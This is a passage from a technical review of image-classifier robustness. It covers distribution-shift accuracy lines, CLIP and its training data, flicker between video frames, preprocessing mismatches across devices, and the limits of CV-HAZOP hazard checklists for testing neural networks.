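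Wrong training labels can reverse the trend too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images they had selected so that the region predicted the label. In one version of the data, they also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker for networks that had not memorised the noise. In a simulation with linear classifiers, adding more noisy data raised standard accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

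This amount of noise is extreme. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and the training labels probably contain similar errors, yet models' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 still fall almost perfectly on a line. The reversals are better read as a warning that engineers who choose a model by its standard accuracy alone may discard the versions that would perform best in service.

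### What CLIP changed

The CLIP models were the first to score far above the lines on several datasets at once. They learn from captioned web pictures with a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for encoding a picture and its own caption similarly and mismatched pairs differently. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP without training it on ImageNet's labels in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The gap between its ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on seven shifted datasets was up to 75% smaller than for standard models.

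They then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate to about three years of progress, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which copies ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. An engineer who adapts a general model to a company's own pictures could likewise see a large gain on those pictures that doesn't extend to pictures from other sources.

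Sources disagree about how much of CLIP's advantage survives such training. Radford and colleagues found that almost all of it disappeared, while *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models keep a significant part. The methods differ, since Radford's team left the image encoder unchanged.

CLIP's advantage is also uneven. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than standard models except under natural shifts. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 CLIP models with 127 other models on ImageNet photographs labelled by what is unusual about them. The CLIP models did better than their overall accuracy would predict on six of ten properties, including size, colour and texture, but worse than the other models on unusual poses and partly visible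 objects. An analyst would list both of these as deviations, and a high average accuracy can hide poor performance on them.

### Training data as the explanation

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions, the wording of class names at test time, and the contrastive loss.

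To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained some networks on these photographs with captions and others on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's effective robustness.

A second experiment used about 15 million Flickr photographs, a collection that does produce robust models, but removed the captions. A network first learned from the pictures alone, then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. So a model can be nearly as robust with almost no use of language.

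Neither changing the wording at test time nor contrastive training on ImageNet's own pictures explained the effect, and the earlier experiments with subsets of training data had already made quantity an unlikely cause. The remaining explanation is the kind of pictures in the training data. The evidence for this is convincing, although the networks in these experiments were much less accurate than the original CLIP. However, this explanation covers every difference between one collection of pictures and another, and Fang and colleagues do not identify which property matters.

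Near-copies of the test pictures in CLIP's training data account for little of its advantage on a test set of sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the web pictures closest to the sketches and retrained CLIP. The retrained model still scored 44.8% on the sketches, whereas a model with its standard accuracy should score about 14% according to the line for ImageNet models.

However, the deletion left many other sketches in the collection. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings. With it, they found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in a collection cleaned in the earlier study were still renditions. They then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million web pictures. The table gives the models'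 average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed misplaced pictures.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. On the photographs in ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, the first model had about the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on unfiltered web pictures. A machine with an ordinary camera could therefore benefit from web-scale training, provided the web contains pictures like the ones it will take. Otherwise, a large collection helps little. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing in CLIP's training data that resembled the handwritten digits in the MNIST test, and CLIP scored 88% on that test, less than a linear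 classifier on raw pixels.

### Predicting a drop with no known cause

DINOv3, one of the 2025 encoders in the ObjectNet comparison, is a test of whether these lines still hold for newer models. Its accuracy was 88.4% on ImageNet and 7.0 points lower on ImageNet-V2. The offset of −0.354, which fits models from 2019 and earlier, predicts a drop of 8.4 points. This is close, given that DINOv3 has a different design from those models and was trained on far more data.

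The old line is badly out of date for ObjectNet, though it is still useful for the other dataset. A line with a slope of 1 through ResNet-152's scores of 78.3% and 29% would predict about 44% for DINOv3, which scored 79.0%.

This kind of forecast reverses the order of a guideword analysis, in which an analyst starts with a cause, such as too little light, and then estimates its effect. A fitted line lets an engineer estimate the loss of accuracy without knowing its cause, and so allow for losses that no entry in the hazard list explains. Fitting the line requires labelled photographs from the new conditions and the scores of several models on them. A line fitted to one city's streets can't reliably predict accuracy in a city nobody has sampled, and because it gives an average, it can't identify which pictures a model will misclassify.

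Each new model also needs a check, because a change of training data can move it off the line. A sample of 1,000 labelled photographs is enough to detect a model that is five points below the forecast, since the standard error at 70% accuracy is about 1.4 points.

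## Video frames, cameras and image-processing software

The one-pixel experiments altered photographs on purpose, so they don't measure how often cameras produce such changes without editing. Video can provide this information, because neighbouring frames usually look the same to a person even though the camera or the object has moved slightly. A classifier that changes its answer between them fails on unedited pictures. Phones and image-processing software provide further evidence, because two devices rarely turn the same scene into the same pixels.

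### Near-identical video frames

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets from the video collections ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. From each video they picked a random anchor frame and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way.

Even frames this close can differ a lot when something moves fast, so four expert reviewers compared every neighbour with its anchor. They rejected pairs with significant motion, a significant change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that appeared in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people can miss large changes when viewing a whole sequence. About 81% of the pairs passed, leaving 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

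The score, pm-k ("plus or minus k frames"), is worst-case accuracy over each set of frames:

acc_pm-k = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ).

Here N is the number of videos, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum is taken over all frames b that the reviewers judged similar to anchor i. The drop from anchor accuracy to pm-10 accuracy is therefore roughly the share of videos in which the classifier gets the anchor right but at least one near-identical neighbour wrong.

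| Classifier | Test set | Anchor frame | Worst frame | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | ImageNet-Vid | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | ImageNet-Vid | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | YouTube-BB | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
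| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | YouTube-BB | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | YouTube-BB | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

The abstract gives median accuracy drops of 16 points on the ImageNet-Vid frames and 10 on the YouTube-BB frames. The YouTube-BB figure looks too low, since the individual results in the appendix have a median of about 15. Training on video frames made the classifiers much more accurate but did not change the size of the drop on ImageNet-Vid.

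Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, did no better. Their usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. Three detectors lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of mAP on the worst frames, with a median loss of 14. When Shankar and colleagues scored only the boxes, the detectors still lost 10.6 to 12.4 points.

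Large visible changes between frames explain little of the drop in accuracy. Without the human review, ResNet-152's accuracy would have dropped by 16.2 points instead of 14.6 on ImageNet-Vid, and by 10.0 instead of 8.2 on YouTube-BB.

### Worst frames and average frames

Scoring each video by its worst frame has a much bigger effect. Suppose a classifier sees 20 videos of 20 frames each and gets 20 of the 400 frames wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-frame accuracy is also 95% if all 20 errors fall in one video, but zero if each video contains one error.

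Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used an average instead. They trained 12 network designs on YouTube-BB frames, once from scratch and once from ImageNet weights, and measured how often a model that was right on the anchor frame was also right on a neighbouring frame. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best of these models lost only about 3% of accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

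Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their stricter score. As a compromise, they also tested every model on the same neighbour of each anchor, the one that most models got wrong. The drop was smaller but still substantial. Labels may also contribute to the difference, because nobody reviewed Gu's frames, and Shankar's reviewers had to correct the labels of 41% of the YouTube-BB anchors they kept.

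If a single wrong frame can trigger an action, the engineer needs the score for the worst frame. If the software combines many frames before it acts, the average score is a better guide, although errors in neighbouring frames are often correlated, so they don't cancel as independent errors would.

The two video sets also appear among the seven shifted datasets in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the CLIP paper. Its summary figures average the anchor and worst-frame accuracies, so they don't show whether CLIP's predictions are more consistent from frame to frame.

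### Whether movement causes the errors

Across their 24 models, Gu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between robustness to neighbouring frames and robustness to small realistic translations. This does not show that translation causes the errors in video, because the correlation was almost as high for changes of colour saturation (0.96) and hue (0.95), and hue seldom changes much within a third of a second. More accurate models did better on all of these tests, which is enough to produce high correlations. As Gu and colleagues suggest, an engineer without suitable video can still test with translations instead. Gaussian noise and pixelation are poorer substitutes, with correlations of 0.65 and −0.1.

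From one video frame to the next, objects turn as well as shift, the light flickers, and the sensor adds new noise. Gu and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213 across pairs, on a scale from 0 to 255. Research on adversarial examples typically allows a change of at most 16. A tiny movement can cause a change this large because a black pixel next to a sharp edge may turn white when the edge moves by one pixel.

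Video compression is harder to rule out. Encoders store some frames whole and others as differences from their neighbours, which can leave faint artefacts. Shankar and colleagues removed one type of frame at a time and concluded that compression was not a significant cause. However, the drop for ResNet-152 shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points when they removed the frames that the encoder predicts from earlier ones. The remaining frames included only 415 of the 1,109 anchors and presumably fewer neighbours per anchor, so the classifier had fewer chances to fail, but compression may still account for part of the drop.

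### One scene, five phones

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) removed movement from the comparison by fixing five phones to a mount. In a darkened room, they photographed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a computer screen, from five angles. A small network, MobileNetV2, classified the photographs, and the team checked its answers by hand. They call a picture unstable if the network is right on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on at least one other's.

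Accuracy was similar on all the phones, between 59% and 64%, but 14 to 17% of the pictures were unstable. Classifications could also differ between photographs from the same phone. A Samsung phone took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching the phone, and the network classified the bottle as a bubble in the first and correctly in the second.

The team then varied one step at a time.

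| What varied | Accuracy | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Program that converts raw sensor data | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | not given | 0.6% |

The third row compares two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. Cidon and colleagues used them as substitutes for the image signal processor, the chip that corrects colours and reduces noise before a phone saves a picture, because no phone gives full access to this chip. The figures imply that switching from ImageMagick to Photoshop turned about 9.5% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.7% from wrong to right. The small effect in the last row came from JPEG decoding, since it disappeared when all the phones loaded PNG files.

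These rates come from one small network tested on five kinds of object, and a photograph of a bottle on a screen differs slightly from a photograph of a real bottle. A more accurate network would make fewer errors, so it would have fewer chances to be unstable. Comparing five phones also gives more chances for disagreement than comparing two. On most unstable pictures the network had low confidence whichever answer it gave, but on some it was very confident with one phone and not with another.

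Further training reduced instability between the iPhone and the Samsung. It was 7.2% after ordinary training on Samsung photographs, and 3.9% when the team also used the matching iPhone photographs and penalised differences between the two sets of features. With ten iPhone photographs per class, it was 4.2%. The drop from 7.2% to 3.9% is a 46% reduction, so the abstract's claim of 75% must use a different starting point.

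### Software that differs between training and use

A classifier can also meet different software in service from the software it trained with. *SysNoise* (2023) measures the cost by training networks with one set of routines and changing a step at a time in testing:

- **Decoding.** A JPEG file stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of waves. Libraries take different shortcuts when they add up the waves, so pixel values differ slightly.
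- **Colour conversion.** Video hardware often stores brightness separately from colour, with fewer samples for colour. Converting back to red, green and blue involves rounding and filling in the missing samples.
- **Resizing.** The benchmark uses 11 routines from two packages, Pillow and OpenCV.
- **Pooling.** ResNet-50's max-pooling layer has an input 112 positions wide, a window of 3, one position of padding on each side and a stride of 2. The output width is (112 − 3 + 2)/2 + 1 = 56.5. The training software rounds this down to 56, but some hardware rounds up to 57, which adds a row and a column to the feature map.

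The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy each mismatch cost. The last column also includes storing the network's numbers at lower precision.

| Network | Accuracy | Decoding | Resizing, average (worst) | Colour | Pooling | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | – | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.3% | 0.2 | 0.4 (1.8) | 1.2 | – | 4.9 |
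| ViT-Base | 84.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.9 | – | 2.9 |

MCUNet, a network for very small processors, was affected most. Detectors were more vulnerable than most classifiers. A Faster R-CNN detector built on ResNet-50 started at 37.4 mAP and lost 3.1 points from the pooling mismatch alone and 10.7 points from all the mismatches together.

*SysNoise* gives accuracy losses and no flip rates, which the phone experiments suggest may be several times higher.

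The simplest remedy is to use the same routines in training and deployment. If engineers don't know which routine a device will use, they can pick one at random for each training step. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear routine scored 76.6% with that routine, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear routine and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour routine. A network trained on a random mixture scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with each of the six routines tested. Ordinary data augmentation helped with some mismatches and made others worse.

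### How a resize routine can move a picture

Two routines called "bilinear" can give different results because they blur by different amounts. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) explains that Pillow widens its filter the more it shrinks a picture, as the sampling theorem requires, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow by default do not. When halving a row, Pillow averages four neighbouring pixels with weights ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛, while a fixed filter averages two. When shrinking by an odd factor, a fixed filter keeps single pixels and ignores those in between, so the picture is aliased before it reaches the network.

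Parmar and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a network computes for two sets of images. When they shrank the same real faces with Pillow and with PyTorch, the distance between the two versions was 4.4. That was larger than the distance of 3.0 between real and computer-generated faces that were both shrunk with Pillow. The Fréchet Inception Distance doesn't measure how many labels would change.

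Routines can also differ in where they sample. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compares the common rules. With a row's pixels numbered from 0 and a scale of s, one rule places output pixel n at position n/s on the original grid. The "half-pixel" rule places it at n/s + ½(1/s − 1). When s = ½, which halves the row, the first rule gives positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and the second gives 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5.

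For example, a row of pixels might be 0 8 8 0 0 0 0 0, with the two nearest pixels averaged wherever a position falls between them. The first rule gives 0 8 0 0 and the second gives 4 4 0 0. Moving the original row half a pixel to the left turns it into 4 8 4 0 0 0 0 0, and the first rule then also gives 4 4 0 0. Switching from the first rule to the second therefore has exactly the same effect as translating the original by half a pixel, which is a quarter of a pixel in the smaller picture.

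Rounding can shift an image by whole pixels or slightly change its size. Suppose software shrinks a 500 × 375 pixel photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels. The longer side should then be 341.33 pixels. Rounding up to 342 instead of down to 341 stretches the picture by about 0.3%. The central 224-pixel crop of the 341-pixel version should start at (341 − 224)/2 = 58.5, which the program must round to 58 or 59. The two resulting crops differ by a one-pixel translation, which is what Azulay and Weiss's crop protocol tests.

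Input size also affects accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test crop one pixel at a time, accuracy rose overall but fluctuated. It dropped each time the crop size reached a multiple of 32 pixels, where the final feature map changes size.

Resizing mistakes can look like camera faults. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes a model that was trained on hospital ultrasound images and then given images from a cheap handheld probe. Squeezing the images into the model's input shape gave an average error of 49.5 mm. Keeping their proportions and adding blank borders reduced it to 16.6 mm. Two thirds of the error therefore came from the resizing, though even the best preprocessing left an error 6.9 times as large as on the hospital's own equipment.

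Newer vision-language models are also sensitive to preprocessing. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) describes tests in which each image was placed inside a larger blank one. Accuracy fell by up to 10%, but hardly at all for models that accept images at their original resolution. The other models must shrink the padded image to fit their input, and this seems to cause the loss.

### Flicker in newer detectors and video models

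*COVTrack++* (2026), a paper on tracking objects in video, shows that a detector can still find an object with high confidence in one frame and low confidence in the next, even when little has visibly changed. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the object disappears from the output.

Tracking software can make a short miss longer. *Albireo* (2026) describes trackers that delete an object after one missed frame and then wait for several new detections before they report it again. *Albireo* instead keeps an object for up to two missed frames and predicts where it should be. As a result, an object that has gone may also stay in the output for two frames. An analyst could describe a short miss with the guideword "intermittent", applied to the detector's output.

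Neither paper measures how often flicker occurs without a visible cause. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that 16% to 29% of pixels in drone video changed label between consecutive sampled frames, across three methods. Some of these changes are legitimate, because the drone moves and the same pixel then shows a different piece of ground. When the researchers used measured depth and camera positions to correct one method's output for the drone's movement, the average over five scenes fell from 30.3% to 26.2%. Camera movement explains only a small part of the flicker, although errors in aligning the frames could account for some of the rest.

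Engineers can monitor flicker without labels. *PTC-IoU* (2026) adds up the confidence that two neighbouring frames share and divides it by their total confidence, counting the shared part once. Suppose a detector finds two cars with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and in the next frame finds only the first, with a confidence of 0.7. The score is 0.7/(1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7) = 0.41. But according to *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), anything that makes the output change less can raise a consistency score, even if it lowers accuracy.

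Evidence on multimodal models that answer questions about video is thinner. These models usually look at a small sample of frames. In *Before It Fades* (2026), slightly shifting the sampled positions kept the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 73.4% and 73.5%, but the paper doesn't count how many individual answers changed. A changed answer would not always be a fault. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) constructs videos in which one choice of sampling positions catches two events and another misses both. With the second choice, the model cannot tell which event came first.

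*Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses disagreement between answers from different frame samples and different models as a warning that an answer may be wrong. It also tests videos that contradict common expectations, where the models can agree on a stable but wrong answer.

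## How far hazards defined by physical deviations capture these failures

A fair test of physical hazard definitions needs a long and careful list of deviations, because an analyst can only look for those that come to mind. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) published such a list in *CV-HAZOP*, which was, to their knowledge, the first extensive HAZOP of computer vision.

### A checklist from light source to algorithm

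Zendel and colleagues start from the idea that every vision program extracts information from pictures. They define information as data to which someone has assigned a meaning, and a hazard as any circumstance or relation that causes information to be lost.

The analysts model vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, and meets objects, often several in turn. A camera turns the light into numbers, and an algorithm processes them. Information can disappear at every step. They classify each hazard by the step where the loss first occurs, even if its effect appears only in the final output.

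The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, the camera's electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. Those of the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. Zendel and colleagues kept the seven standard guidewords and added ten for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" and "faster/slower".

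That makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some made no sense, such as "close" applied to the camera's electronics, and others had several meanings. After a year of work, the list had 947 entries. At least three authors covered each location and then compared results. The table gives some simplified examples.

| Location and parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
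| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | No reliable match between two views |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The program confuses one object with another |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Underexposure hides details |

The list is meant for choosing test pictures. There are about 10^739,811 possible grey pictures of 640 × 480 pixels, so nobody can test them all. In a shorter article, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger propose sorting pictures into equivalence classes, such as all pictures that contain glare, and testing a program on a representative of each class. Engineers testing a car's vision system could then "systematically select the right 100 km" instead of driving a million kilometres.

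### Evidence that the listed hazards matter

Zendel and colleagues validated the list on stereo matching, which estimates distance by finding the same point in pictures from two side-by-side cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task, 552 not applicable, and 106 impossible to assess from existing test pictures. They then outlined examples of the relevant hazards in three public datasets.

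Next, the team ran six matching methods and counted the pixels whose match was off by more than two pixels. The table shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole pictures.

| Method | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
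| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

Every ratio is above 1, and the median is 1.63. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as whole pictures, so the outlined places were harder. The KITTI column is the least reliable, because the true distance is known for only 46% of the pixels. Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), reprints a longer version of the study with significance tests. Cross-scale aggregation was not significant at the 5% level in those tests.

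The experiment shows that listed hazards go with more errors, but it can't show whether most errors come from listed hazards, which an engineer needs to know before relying on the list. Suppose the outlines filled a tenth of the picture area and errors were 1.63 times as common inside them. The outlines would then contain 16% of the errors. Some of the other 84% might still have come from listed hazards, because the experts only had to outline each hazard once per dataset.

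All six methods follow fixed rules rather than using a trained network. In a later study, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote the checklist as 117 specific entries for stereo matching and searched popular datasets for an example of each. They found usable examples of 48 entries and no examples of 50 others. Pictures with hazards tended to be harder for every method they tried, including MC-CNN, which matches points with a neural network.

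Evidence also comes from networks that label every pixel of a road scene. The 2018 paper *WildDash* introduced a set of dashcam pictures that lets engineers trace a failure to a visual risk factor. In *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, Murschitz (2018) describes how the team reduced the checklist to ten groups of hazards, such as blur and underexposure. They rated each hazard in each picture as absent, low or high, and collected more than 15 pictures for every hazard and level.

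For three of the networks listed on the WildDash benchmark's website, reflections, smudges or water on the windscreen lowered the score by 33 to 39%. Particles such as fog and rain lowered it by 22 to 42%, and underexposure by 20 to 28%. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which describes a larger version of the dataset, also reports that visual hazards reduce output quality.

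The exact percentages are probably too high, because of the formula behind them:

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1.

Here "none", "low" and "high" are a network's scores on pictures at each level of the hazard. Suppose a network scores 30 without the hazard, 36 at the low level and 33 at the high level. It scores better at both hazard levels than without the hazard, but the formula gives 33/36 − 1, a loss of 8%. Choosing the minimum and the maximum makes random variation look like an effect, much as ranking the settings did for ObjectNet. Still, chance is unlikely to produce losses of a third or more in all three networks.

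So physical hazards matter for trained networks. According to the summary of a talk at NAVER LABS Europe, Zendel thinks deep learning and classical methods need comparable scrutiny when people create test sets. But these studies cover stereo matching and pixel labelling, and none of them tested a deep network that classifies whole images.

### Five failures compared with the checklist

The table answers three questions about each failure found in image classifiers. The answers are inferences from the checklist's design and the classifier experiments. Zendel and colleagues did not assess these failures.

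| Failure | Is there a parameter for it? | Does a larger deviation mean a larger effect? | Would full coverage reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel translation | Yes, position, but it has no expected value | Only weakly | No |
| One-pixel rescaling | Yes, size or distance | Not reliably | No |
| Lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 | None known | Cannot be tested without a parameter | Only by accident |
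| Lower accuracy with ObjectNet's poses and backgrounds | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but not which setting is to blame |
| Changed resize routine | Yes, in the camera's electronics | There is no common scale | Only if the test runs the deployed software |

If a camera's 60-degree view spans 224 pixels, a one-pixel translation corresponds to a turn of about a quarter of a degree. The stereo checklist has an entry for two cameras that have moved slightly relative to each other, because stereo matching depends on their exact alignment. A single camera has no second camera to serve as a reference for such a shift.

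The effect also doesn't grow steadily with the distance moved. For DINOv2, the flip rate at one pixel was already more than half the rate for translations of up to nine pixels. In theory, a circular translation of 32 pixels can leave the pooled features of a network like ResNet-50 unchanged even though a translation of one pixel changes them. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues recommend test pictures in which a hazard gradually gets stronger, to find the point where a program fails. An engineer who did this by translating a picture in steps of 32 pixels could miss the problem.

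**Rescaling.** Enlarging an object from 100 to 101 pixels is like moving it from 10 metres away to 9.9. "Object larger than expected" is a natural entry in a hazard list, but no analyst would count ten centimetres as a deviation for a camera that sees objects at all distances. Larger changes are not reliably worse. When Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test crop, accuracy rose overall but dipped at multiples of 32 pixels.

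Nobody has found a physical property that accounts for the lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2. A hazard checklist could still expose the drop by accident, because engineers who fill gaps in their coverage have to take new photographs. If accuracy fell on these photographs, the engineers might blame the hazards they had just added. Testing on hazard-free photographs from the same new collection would guard against this mistake.

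ObjectNet has 4 rooms, 3 camera positions and 50 orientations, which give 600 possible combinations. An analyst who wanted one photograph of each setting would need 57, which would cover at most a tenth of the combinations. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard error with 57 photographs is about 6 points, so a drop of 40 points would be obvious. But one photograph per setting could not show which settings caused the drop.

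**Resizing.** Zendel and colleagues count the preparation of image data as part of the camera, and the stereo checklist includes faults such as non-square pixels and a wrong brightness scale. "Resize routine other than expected" would fit well in that checklist. However, coverage counts the hazards visible in test pictures. The resize routine is part of the software, so a test set that stores pictures already resized would hide a change to it.

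### The argument that a physical checklist is incomplete

These comparisons suggest a general argument. It is an inference from the experiments, and Zendel and colleagues do not make it. It runs as follows:

1. Each entry in a physical checklist describes a deviation that people can recognise in a scene or picture.
2. A test set has full coverage when it contains at least one picture for every relevant entry.
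3. Some pairs of pictures match exactly the same entries, yet the classifier gets one right and the other wrong.
4. A test set can contain the picture that the classifier gets right without the one that it gets wrong.
5. Therefore, a classifier can pass a test with full coverage and still fail on a picture that shows no new deviation.

This section describes entries using the checklist's own method. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues told analysts to write down what they would expect to see in a test picture, and suggested that the affected part fill about 1/64 of it. The section also uses their definition of coverage, which requires at least one example of each entry. They acknowledge that representative statistics need more than one.

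The claim about pairs has the most direct support. ResNet-50 sometimes labels a photograph differently when it is shifted by one pixel, even though the scene and lighting are the same. In unedited video, a classifier can also label one frame correctly and a nearly identical neighbouring frame incorrectly.

Adding more pictures per entry would only slowly reduce the risk of missing the bad member of a pair. Suppose a classifier is right on all 16 pictures of some hazard, the smallest number that meets the standard Murschitz describes. At 95% confidence, it could still be wrong on up to 17% of such pictures, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) is more pessimistic about test sets in general.

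This conclusion concerns only what passing a test proves, not whether the checklist names the right causes. ImageNet-V2 makes it plausible that classifiers also often fail on pictures with no listed deviation, which would be a stronger claim. But nobody has labelled its photographs using the checklist, and some may contain small objects, odd poses or poor light.

The importance of the narrower conclusion also depends on what people claim the list can do. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues wrote that including all relevant hazards would "ensure completeness of test datasets". The argument counts against that claim, but they also said the list was not final. By 2023 it had grown to 1,470 entries, and Zendel wrote in the thesis that test data can never completely match the open world.

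### Whether the algorithm location already covers aliasing

Zendel and colleagues could reply that their model already contains the cause of the flips. They name the sampling theorem as one of the model's sources. They also include the algorithm as a location in the model, and they found a meaning for every combination of the algorithm's parameters with the seven standard guidewords.

One entry in the stereo checklist, which Zendel reprints in the thesis, comes close to describing the problem. It applies the guideword "no" to the blur of the lens, giving "no optical blurring before discretisation", and lists aliasing as the consequence. A strided layer without a blur has the same fault at a later stage of processing. An analyst who applied the entry to the network would arrive at the remedy Zhang proposed in 2019, which is to blur before downsampling.

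This reply shows that guidewords can express aliasing. It does not support a purely physical definition of hazards, because the new entry describes the program, not the scene or the camera. The entry also fits poorly with HAZOP, which looks for departures from the design intention. The designers of ResNet-50 intended its strides and did not include a blur, so the flips occur when everything works as designed.

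An entry about the algorithm would not improve coverage either, since no test picture can show it. All 117 entries for stereo matching come from the other six locations, probably because the analysts had to describe each entry as something visible. An entry about the algorithm is useful in a design review, where an engineer could check whether every subsampling layer has a blur.

Defining a hazard as a loss of information causes a further difficulty. A circular translation loses no information, because moving the pixels back restores the picture exactly. The network does lose information when it subsamples, but the polyphase layer of Chaman and Dokmanić discards just as many values as an ordinary subsampling layer, and a network built with it never changed its answer after a circular translation by whole pixels. Every classifier has to discard nearly everything in a picture, since a choice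 among 1,000 labels carries at most ten bits. Changes in its answer after a translation depend on whether it discards the same content from the original picture and the translated copy.

Zendel and colleagues say that they do not use "information" in the strict mathematical sense. They could therefore count any wrong label as a loss of meaning, and whatever led to it as a hazard. The definition would then cover every failure, but it would no longer help an analyst find failures in advance.

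### Physical properties that predict failures

Another objection is that physical properties predict many of the flips. Azulay and Weiss found the most flips in photographs with small objects or an unusual composition, so checklist entries for distance and additional objects would lead testers to the photographs where flips are common.

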